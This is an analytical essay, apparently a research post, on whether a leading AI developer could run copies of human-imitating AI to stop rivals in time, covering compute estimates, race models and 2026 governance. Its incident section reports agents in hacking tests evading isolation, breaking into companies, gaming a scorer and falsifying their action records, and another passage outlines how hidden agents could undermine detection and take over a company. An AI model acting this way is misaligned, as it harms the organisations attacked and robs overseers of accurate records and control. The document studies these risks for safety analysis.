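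One company's rate doesn't apply to every developer, since Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in the same month. The rate also measures how quickly a developer is approaching a dangerous level, but not how far it still has to go.

### The thresholds companies set for themselves

Company safety policies come closest to an official definition of dangerous AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 companies that have published such policies. Most describe levels of ability that would pose a severe risk, and the companies compare test results with those levels to decide when they need stronger safeguards.

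A threshold like this has to come early to be useful. By the time its research reaches double speed, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its AI development. Crossing the threshold doesn't show that takeover is near, and anyone who assumed it did would set the line for dangerous AI too low. Each company also decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. None of the 12 companies on the list is Chinese, so the list doesn't help judge DeepSeek or Moonshot.

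### The break-ins of 2026

Smith (2025) reported in November that Anthropic had disrupted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. People had chosen the targets of that attack, but in the summer of 2026, AI systems broke into real companies during tests without anyone asking them to attack those companies.

The largest case began on 8 July, when OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent had to exploit a flaw in a practice program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and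 files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden data for any exercise, so they had little need to steal answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the others. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

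Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. An outsider watching only OpenAI's public models would have missed this prototype.

This was serious harm, and some of the agents' behaviour is relevant to survival. The agents organised themselves for days without their developer noticing, and at least one handed its work to a successor. But they were trying to pass a test, and their activity dropped after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The investigators didn't study what agents did as their runs ended, so they can't say whether any agent tried to prolong its run. They had six days on site and relied on AI to read most of the transcripts. Their remit also excluded a later incident that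 might have been better evidence about survival, in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

Nine days after OpenAI first disclosed the break-in, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September it added a fourth case, which its first search of 141,000 transcripts had missed, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. The developers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate these cases independently, with access to its transcripts and employees.

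A configuration error can't explain every case. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges. Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, and Google confirmed in September that Gemini had broken into three companies.

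These models were taking hacking tests, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards it builds into its public models. The break-ins are therefore better evidence of what the systems can do than of how often they would do it. METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major companies, according to The Decoder. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions in order to finish hard tasks or appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

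### From break-ins to takeover

Serious harm has therefore come well before any demonstrated capacity for takeover. People disagree about how long this gap will last. After the investigation, Cotra thought agents would probably be able, within six months, to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. She described how this might lead to takeover without another leap in the agents' own skill. Hidden agents could weaken the systems meant to find them, while the company kept buying chips and training better models that they could recruit. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the hidden agents would gain control of the company, and governments might by then depend on its systems.

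A reader listed possible routes to takeover, including robots, biological weapons and superhuman persuasion, and thought most would not be available within six months. This doesn't conflict with Cotra's forecast, which was about hidden deployments. But by her argument, the time between survival and takeover could depend on how quickly the company trains its next model, and that training may take only months.

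She also noted that the agents in July were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that did try to hide might leave much less evidence, so not seeing another obvious incident would be a poor reason to think rivals' systems were still far from survival.

Four developers reported break-ins between July and September. Anthropic had urged other companies to check their records, so the reports may have come closer together than the abilities did. Still, the timing fits the general tests, in which leading developers are a few months apart. If developers also reach survival a few months apart, stopping the fastest rival will gain the leader only a few months before the next one gets there.

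### What happens when the line is in the wrong place

Suppose a judge decides that takeover requires agents that can do a year's work on their own, and so arrives at the middle case's 29-week window. If three months' work would be enough, and the length of work agents can do alone doubles every four months, the rival reaches the threshold two doublings (about 35 weeks) sooner, which is six weeks before the leader finishes. The leader might meanwhile have started a 26-week trial of its imitations, believing that it had time.

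A judge who treats the break-ins as proof that rivals have already built dangerous general AI makes the opposite mistake and sets r to zero. In the middle case, the leader has 91 weeks of training left and a 10-week head start, so it appears to be 81 weeks too late. It might then give up on a plan that still had 29 weeks to spare, or try to catch up by skipping its safety checks or adding heavy reinforcement learning.

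Calculating the window twice, once to survival and once to takeover, would limit both errors. If the leader can finish and deploy its imitations before any rival's system reaches survival, it doesn't need to know exactly where the takeover threshold is. If it can finish only after a rival's system reaches survival but before takeover, its imitations will also need a way to find and stop a system that its own developer can no longer switch off.

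## Estimating how many copies the leader can run

Watching laboratories, winning people's trust and hunting for hidden systems all take a lot of labour, and an imitation does this work only about as well as a person. The plan therefore depends on N, the number of copies the leader can run at once.

### Why numbers might make up for intelligence

The blogger and philanthropist Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AI could overpower humanity without being more intelligent than people. If it could do whatever a person can do from a computer, it could win by having more workers and more resources. He compared it to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. Karnofsky was warning about AI with bad goals, but Cohen's leader would rely on the same advantage.

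Extra copies help most when the work divides into separate tasks. If an imitation wins over three strangers in ten, a thousand copies that each approach a different stranger should win over about 300. They would do much worse if they all approached the same suspicious official, because they would make mostly the same mistakes.

Rivals can run copies too, and a leader with 1.1 times a rival's compute can run only 10% more copies of a model of the same size. Running many copies therefore gives the leader an advantage over people and over rivals that don't yet have a capable agent, but very little advantage over a rival already running dangerous agents of its own.

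### How many copies the plan needs

Cohen was fairly sure that 7 billion copies would be enough. He assigned one imitation to monitor each person on Earth, because he thought monitoring would take more labour than any other part of keeping control. He added that one person could realistically watch ten others, which would reduce the number to 700 million. (The world's population has since passed 8 billion, so both figures would now be somewhat higher.) He thought a discussion might convince him that 1,000 copies were enough, but he wasn't ready to defend a number that low.

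Whether the leader needs 7 billion copies or 1,000 depends largely on whom the copies have to watch. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000 in 2025. If each copy watched ten of them, 1,000 copies would be enough. That figure leaves out smaller developers, governments and anyone who has stolen a model, so the leader would need more copies as more people become able to build dangerous AI.

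### From N = f to hundreds of thousands

Cohen first estimated that the leader could run very few copies. In his 2019 design, the system keeps learning while it works, so each working copy needs about as much computing power as training does. If the rival's computers can support one such learner, the leader's can support f of them at the same speed, which is only 1.25 copies when f is 1.25. These copies would reach human level at around the time the rival took over the world. Cohen concluded that the question was whether N = f copies would be enough.

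The leader can run far more copies if it finishes training first and then uses the same chips to run them. Cohen also suggested a compromise in which the system updates its models less and less often, or the leader gradually moves chips from searching for better models to running the best one so far. Either would preserve some of the learning that deferral depends on.

A simple calculation shows how many copies the freed chips could run. Let P be the number of parameters the model uses for each token, D the number of tokens it trains on and T the length of training in seconds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each active parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the model takes about 2P operations per token. Training takes about 6P, because working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as making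 the prediction. A cluster that finishes training in T seconds therefore performs 6PD/T operations a second, and can generate

(6PD/T) ÷ 2P = 3D/T tokens a second

The model's size cancels out of the estimate because a larger model needs a larger cluster to train in the same time. A cluster that can train a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days can generate about 5.8 million tokens a second.

Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 8 tokens a second. If each copy ran at 10 tokens a second, the cluster could run about 580,000 copies. Since they don't need to rest, they would work as many hours as 2.4 million people on a 40-hour week.

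Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Training processes many tokens in parallel, but each copy generates its tokens one after another, so the chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory. If generating text is a tenth as efficient as training, the cluster can run only 58,000 copies.

Copies that have to remember a lot need even more computing power. Epoch AI estimated that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second in response to prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in response to prompts of 128,000. An imitation with months of conversations to remember would be closer to the 128,000-token case, although the leader could save some computing power by storing the processed record.

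The leader may run out of people to answer deferrals before it runs out of chips. In the travel-agent experiment, the system deferred on about 1.5 per cent of steps. If 580,000 copies working at human speed deferred as often, about 8,700 people would have to be answering deferrals at any moment, which would take about 36,500 full-time employees. With 100 people on duty, the leader could support only about 6,700 copies.

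Dai was unsure whether a safe imitation would cost more to run than other AI systems. He suggested it might, because a developer who insists on an accurate copy of a person has less freedom to make the system efficient.

### Published estimates

Karnofsky calculated that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He assumed that training would take 10<sup>30</sup> operations and that each copy would need 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years of work. If each copy runs at 10 tokens a second, his assumptions imply training on about 33 quadrillion tokens. That is over 2,000 times as many as in the example above, which is why his figure is so much larger.

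*Counting AGIs* (2024) quotes a much lower estimate for GPT-4, that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies in parallel at 10 words a second. It also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who expected that the resources used to train a future powerful model would be enough to run millions of copies of it.

More recent estimates start from the chips that companies have or will soon have. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI was generating about 19 trillion tokens a day. At the human rate of 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day, that equals the thinking of 80 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, and by that standard OpenAI's tokens equaled the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Combining the two methods gave a central estimate of 7 million.

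The *Compute Forecast* in the 2025 scenario AI 2027 projected that a leading company would run a million copies of its AI at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents could run on all the AI chips that manufacturers are likely to produce from 2025 to 2027.

| Estimate | Computing power | Number of copies |
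|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | Enough to train the first human-level AI, around 2036 | Several hundred million, for a year |
| *Counting AGIs*, 2024 | OpenAI's, for GPT-4 | 300,000 |
| AI 2027, 2025 | 6 per cent of a leading company's in late 2027 | 1 million, at 50 times human speed |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | OpenAI's chips for running models | Equivalent to 7 million workers (90 per cent interval 400,000 to 300 million) |
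| Li and Bye, October 2026 | All AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 | 33–171 million of the best models, or 1.9 billion of a cheaper one |

A large developer can run far more copies than the 580,000 in the example, because it has many more chips than one training run of that size requires. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's chips for running models perform about 10<sup>25</sup> operations a day, slightly more than the total needed to train a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The leader could also run copies on its research chips, since Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* suggests that experiments account for most of the cost of AI.

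If the leader had a tenth of the chips in Li and Bye's estimate, roughly OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, it could run between 3 million and 17 million copies of a model that needs as much compute as today's best. A few million is a reasonable starting figure for a leader of that size, and tens of thousands for one with only one modest cluster. Both figures are well above Cohen's 1,000 but far below 700 million. Even the whole world's chips could run 700 million copies only if the imitation needed as little compute as DeepSeek V4 Pro, the less demanding model in the table.

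### Growth paid for by the copies

Cohen also asked whether ten could earn enough to pay for a rapidly growing number of copies. The leader would use some of its computing power to make money, buy more computing power with it, and repeat. If the number of copies doubles every k months, then after t months the leader has 2<sup>t/k</sup> times as many as it started with.

Nobody sells human imitations yet, so the best available guide is the revenue of a company that sells AI's work. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $65 billion by the end of July 2026, doubling about every 3.2 months. Some of that growth came from overtaking OpenAI. The two companies' combined revenue grew 4.7-fold in 2025, doubling every 5.4 months, and grew faster in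 2026, when the latest doubling took about four months.

Growing from ten copies to 1,000 takes 6.6 doublings, or 21 months at Anthropic's rate and 36 at the two companies' combined rate for 2025. The middle case's window is 29 weeks, or less than seven months, in which ten copies would become about 40 at best. A project that can train an imitation can run far more than ten copies from the start, but growing from 7 million copies to 700 million takes just as long as growing from ten to 1,000.

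The table shows how much several quantities would grow during the windows in the middle and high cases. For the high case, m is 100 weeks and r is 110 weeks.

| Growth rate | Per year | In 29 weeks | In 116 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, January 2025 to July 2026 | 14-fold | 4.3-fold | 350-fold |
| Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue, 2025 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 31 |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | 4 | 2.2 | 22 |
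| The world's capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 2.3 | 30 |
| The world's AI computing power | 3.3 | 1.9 | 14 |

Revenue is a poor guide to N because a company can raise it without running more copies, by charging more or selling better models. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than its spending on computing, and the spending is probably the better guide. Earnings also don't pay for all of the growth. The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI together burn more than $30 billion a year, mostly on training.

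Much of the money for new chips comes from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing Anthropic's new computers and data centres, with Google and the chip company Broadcom promising to cover some of the losses if the payments stop. A leader with similar backers could grow faster than its profits alone would allow. But the computers in this deal arrive in stages over more than a year, so if deliveries began at the start of a 29-week window, about half might arrive after it closed.

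An imitation may also earn less each quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023. If the price of the imitations' work fell as fast, the leader would have to sell nearly twice as much work each quarter as in the one before to keep its income steady. Other companies can avoid this by selling better models, but the leader has promised to keep its system within human limits. Epoch AI measured performance in mathematics, science and games, so prices may fall more slowly for work that depends on people's trust.

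The supply of chips limits everyone's growth. The world's AI computing power doubles about every seven months (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). Li found that capacity to run agents grew faster because newer chips suit this work better (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, a Russian news report on the same figures, adds that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow. It also reports that the newest chips delivered only about half the predicted output in one test. To keep up with Anthropic's revenue growth, the leader would have to take chips from other users.

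Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry couldn't buy enough computing power to meet demand. Li and Bye, however, think supply might outgrow demand and leave a glut of AI agents. Either would slow a leader that uses its copies' earnings to run more copies, because it can't easily buy chips in a shortage and its copies earn less in a glut.

A project can reassign chips faster than it can buy more. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, measured by what customers would pay for it, had recently been doubling about every month. A leader could increase the number of imitations it runs just as quickly until it had no more chips to reassign.

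### Rivals that start earning sooner

Dai objected that rivals could sell agents for jobs that require little understanding of people, and buy more computers, while the leader was still training.

Coding has turned out to be such a job. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue largely because of its coding tools, according to The Decoder. Customers want code that works, and an agent can often test its code without predicting what people will think of it.

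In Cohen's case, with constant computing power on both sides, the leader finishes in week 80 and the rival in week 110. Suppose the rival starts selling coding agents in week 40, and that its computing power then doubles every 5.4 months, or about 23.5 weeks. It has more computing power than the leader within eight weeks. If k is now the doubling time in weeks, the 70 weeks of training it still has to do at its original pace take

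k × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + 70 × ln 2 ÷ k) ≈ 38 weeks

The rival finishes in week 78, two weeks before the leader instead of 30 weeks after it. The rival also has about two and a half times the leader's computing power, so it can run more copies.

The leader could sell coding agents too. If its computing power grew at the same rate from week 40, it would finish in week 66 and have a window of about 12 weeks. However, serving customers would take up chips it could otherwise use for training, and rivals could learn from its products.

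The objection is weaker if the leader's only serious rivals are Chinese. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, and export controls limit the chips they can buy. But if such a rival doubled its computing power every 5.4 months from the day it started, the high case's window would shrink from 116 weeks to about 55, or from 49 to 24 if the imitation is the harder system to train.

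## Judging whether the leader could stop its rivals, and how they would respond

Even with a few million copies of its AI, the leader's plan fails unless they can make every rival stop. The leader could use them to manipulate and watch people in secret, persuade people openly, strengthen the world's defences, or help negotiate a pause. The method has to work within the window, and should preferably be one that people would accept if they knew about it. Acceptance also has practical value, because a company tricked into stopping can start again when it discovers the trick.

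### What the copies could do

Secret manipulation and surveillance come closest to what Cohen described in 2019. But the leader would have to stop every rival. If each of ten rivals has a 90 per cent chance of stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all ten stop is only about 35 per cent.

The operation also gets harder to hide as it grows. If each of a thousand deceptions has one chance in a thousand of being discovered, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will be. Copies of one volunteer tend to make the same mistakes, so a laboratory that caught one copy would know how to look for the others. A company also has directors, lenders and customers who want it to carry on, so misleading some of its researchers might delay it by only a few weeks.

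Surveillance would show the leader that a rival was getting close, but wouldn't stop it. It is more useful as inspection, with the rival's consent. Anthropic's wider search for break-ins, for example, covered 481 million transcripts. At ten minutes each, a person would need 80 million hours to read them. Working at the same speed, the 580,000 AI copies that one modest cluster might run could finish in about six days.

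Some companies already let inspectors in. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access. But a rival would have good reason to refuse copies of the leader's AI as inspectors, since they would belong to a competitor and could manipulate the rival's staff as well as a skilled person can.

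Cohen assumed in *Just Imitate Humans?* that someone would have to convince the serious laboratories, so open persuasion was part of the plan from the start. Evidence of danger seems to have made persuasion easier in 2026. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. On 3 September, lawmakers called such incidents a warning shot in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). By 30 November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits for the whole industry.

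That took about 19 weeks from the first disclosure, out of a 29-week window in the middle case, and it has not yet produced a binding limit. The imitations might speed things up by explaining the evidence to thousands of officials and engineers individually. But people who knew that the leader had a skilled manipulator would have good reason to doubt most of what the leader told them, so it would probably do better to let outsiders examine the evidence themselves.

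Defensive work needs less trust. Copies could repair software, protect model weights from thieves and look for hidden agents, and few people would object. This work doesn't stop a rival from training a more capable system, but it makes a takeover harder, which increases r and lengthens the window by the same amount.

Rivals' systems would keep improving while the leader kept its own within human limits. The computer scientist Boaz Barak has suggested using trustworthy AI to stay ahead of untrustworthy AI and keep it too weak to endanger the world. The blogger thezvi, in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to set one. A negotiated pause could provide that cap if the important rivals joined and didn't cheat.

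### Dai's objections and Cohen's replies

Dai doubted that human imitations could establish a singleton without triggering a war that the leader might lose. Cohen had no plan for avoiding a war, but his intuition was that a few dozen people could work out the details in a year. He offered to lower his confidence if Dai didn't share that intuition, and Dai didn't. A year is longer than the window in the middle case, so the planning would have to begin while the system was still in training.

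Dai also thought that nobody had yet found a very robust way for a few people to keep power over many. Cohen considered this a familiar problem that rulers had often solved. He called the situation "a dictator's dream" because whoever runs the imitations has total surveillance, controls the information they see, and can reward or punish them at almost no cost. Making imitations happy takes only a little computing time, whereas making real people happy usually takes money.

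His answer is fairly convincing for the copies, but the leader would have none of these advantages over people outside. It couldn't choose what a foreign government sees, reward it for free or watch all its officials.

Dai still worried that running such a structure might corrupt the values of the people at the top. The features that reassured Cohen make this more likely, because rulers whose subjects can't leave, complain or surprise them have nobody to correct them. Cohen said the scheme would come close to an existential catastrophe if the imitations were conscious and experienced their work as imprisonment, although he thought careful choice of the training data could prevent that. Dai concluded that the idea might be worth including in a portfolio of approaches, though he was sceptical of all of them.

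### One decisive act or many people's decisions

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to let its owner dominate the world. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that whether the first project gets one depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A lead of a few months would probably be decisive if that transition takes days, but not if it takes decades.

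Cohen's leader can't gain an advantage in this way, because its imitations never go far beyond human ability. Even a monopoly may achieve little if its owner is unwilling to use force. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949. It proposed international control in 1946, failed to get agreement, and did not use its weapons to prevent the Soviet test.

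In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that developers can't simply agree to hold back, because two years after the leading one is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He concluded that the leader needs to use its AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. To show the scale, he gave the example of destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that train AI, though he said this was not his actual proposal. He added that nobody had named an act weak enough to be safe but strong enough to work. Cohen's plan is an attempt to find one.

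Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely by planning to force everyone else to stop, a laboratory gives the others reason to distrust it and to race. He preferred a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions bring about the same result by legitimate means.

The events of 2026 partly support both of them. Governments and companies reacted to evidence within months, as Critch would expect, but they have not agreed on anything that would hold back a determined developer. For a leader with human imitations, though, Critch's approach looks more practical, because people already explain, inspect, draft and negotiate well, while a single act that stopped every developer in the world would probably take more than human ability.

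The leader's rivals might also copy whatever worked. In *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption* (2019), Christiano considered the idea that if one side has a good way to gain influence, the other can usually imitate it and gain influence in proportion to its resources. He was thinking of people competing with AI that doesn't share their values, and he listed many ways the assumption could fail. If the assumption held for two companies, a leader with 1.1 times its rival's compute would end up with about 52 per cent of their combined influence, far too little to make it a singleton.

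Copying the leader won't help rivals if the leader can block them first, for instance by getting a law passed or their supply of chips cut off. The leader's few months would be most useful for steps like these, and much less useful for winning people's trust, since rivals could start doing that a few months later.

Work on coups raises a separate concern that a successful leader could then seize power itself. People seizing power have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could remove that need. The main risks it identifies are AI workers loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties trained into AI systems, and powerful abilities that only a few people can use. As safeguards, it recommends rules on how AI may be used, audits for hidden loyalties, and access for several independent parties.

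The leader's plan is designed to give it a loyal workforce and exclusive access. A faithful human imitation offers one protection, because it should refuse an outrageous order about as often as the volunteer it imitates would. But the happy, well-meaning volunteers Cohen wanted might also refuse to deceive strangers for months. The leader could avoid this by hiding the purpose of the work from its copies, but then they also wouldn't know when to refuse to help with a coup.

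### How a race affects caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, and the AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets a payoff of 0. A team gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team is just as happy when a rival wins safely as when it does so itself, while if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

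Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the gap between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ, so its expected payoff from racing is also just under s − Δ. Its payoff from letting the leader win is s(1 − e). Racing is better for it whenever

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ/e

The leader therefore goes no higher than Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is at least as large as e.

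To apply this to the earlier estimates, suppose full precautions would take the leader 40 weeks. A 10-week head start then corresponds to a Δ of 0.25. The table shows the chance that the winner's AI is safe.

| Head start | e = 1 | e = 0.5 | e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (low case) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 weeks (middle case) | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 39 weeks (high case) | 98% | 100% | 100% |

Halving the enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. This supports Critch, because a leader that means to shut its rivals down gives them good reason to treat losing as a disaster. If its plan raises enmity (e) from 0.25 to 1, the leader needs four times the lead to be equally careful.

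In the model, teams can also take more risks when they know more about each other. Suppose two teams have an e of 1 and are each equally likely to have any capability from 0 to 1. If neither knows even its own capability, both choose a safety of one-half. The winner's safety averages only one-third if each team knows both capabilities, because a team that sees it is just behind knows that a small cut in safety would put it ahead. Publishing test scores could therefore make a race more dangerous, although an agreement to slow down is hard to check without them.

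The model leaves out governments, and its teams can't make agreements. It realistically assumes that caution takes resources. OpenAI uses 20 per cent extra compute to monitor its systems for safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If caution meant that everything a leader did took 20 per cent more compute, an f of 1.1 would fall to about 0.92, and the leader would no longer have a lead in compute.

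Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects this kind of race. He says he wants to set an example that competitors have to follow to attract staff and customers, rather than beat careless developers to the finish with a safer system. He acknowledges that the example is more influential when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic is still leading others to race towards superintelligence, and could set the same example from second place. The leader Cohen describes has less freedom to fall back, because its plan depends on finishing first.

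### The threat of sabotage

A government that expects to lose the race can also attack the leader. In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that states use this threat to deter one another. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as physical attacks on data centres. They thought the major powers were already in this situation.

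The reasoning resembles a simple bet. Let q be the chance a government gives to the leading project succeeding, V what the government would lose if it did, and C the cost of sabotage, including any retaliation. Sabotage looks worthwhile when

q × V > C

A government that puts q at 20 per cent will resort to sabotage if the harm to itself from doing so would be less than a fifth of what it stands to lose. The leader is supposed to foresee this and hold back.

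This threat may be less stable than the nuclear one. A missile launch is hard to miss, but a training run looks much like any other use of a data centre, and a new idea can put a project far ahead without any visible sign. A government could attack a harmless project, or a dangerous one whose owner had already copied the weights elsewhere. A hotline for reporting AI incidents, which the United States and China have taken steps to establish, should prevent some false alarms. But relations between the two countries are not improving overall, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

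Cohen's leader plans to use its copies to stop everyone else from building powerful AI. That purpose would interest a foreign government more than any assurance that the copies are no cleverer than people. If the leader announced the plan, V would be plain to everyone. If it kept the plan secret and somebody found out, foreign governments would have to guess how far it had got, and might well overestimate its progress. An attack that delayed only the leader by 30 weeks would use up the middle case's entire window, even if it didn't lead to the war Dai feared.

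The same threat could help the leader if it made reckless projects hold back. But governments would have to tell human imitations from dangerous reinforcement learners, and they might not care about the difference if either could put a foreign company in charge.

### What governments did in 2026

The most forceful intervention so far came from the leading companies' own government. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A June executive order had called for voluntary government access to top models before release and disclaimed any licensing requirement, but the Lawfare article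 treats the result as licensing in practice.

The withdrawal lasted 19 days, or more than a quarter of a 10-week head start. Anthropic probably lost less time than that, because taking a model away from customers doesn't stop the company from using it or training the next one. But a government that can do this can probably go further, so the leader can't count on being free to use its lead. A project that had begun deceiving officials would be an obvious target for government action.

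The episode also suggests a quicker way to stop an American rival than infiltrating it. A government can openly order a company to stop, and the company can challenge the order in court. The leader would then need to convince a few responsible officials instead of thousands of employees. This would not stop foreign rivals, and a government might use the same powers to favour a company it liked.

By September, the White House was asking for cooperation. On the 29th, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a one-page accord, described in National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Each company promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. The companies later agreed to hire auditors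 by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

None of this limits how capable a model may be. Auditors could at least give a cautious leader a trustworthy account of how close its rivals are, if the companies let them share what they find.

### Limits that companies might agree on

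On 28 July, employees of the leading AI laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask the government to start slowing it. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

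The signatories of the open letter that thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told reporters that pacing AI was in everyone's interest.

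In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text, as a measure for such limits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the model's average prediction error in bits, so a model with an average error of 3 bits per token is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki published OpenAI's own record of this error, known as a loss curve, and admitted that it would show competitors where the company stood.

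Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal on 30 November. They want laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise the limit as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that they also said OpenAI favours a competitive industry over a race with a single winner. That preference conflicts with Cohen's plan, which is a race with a single winner.

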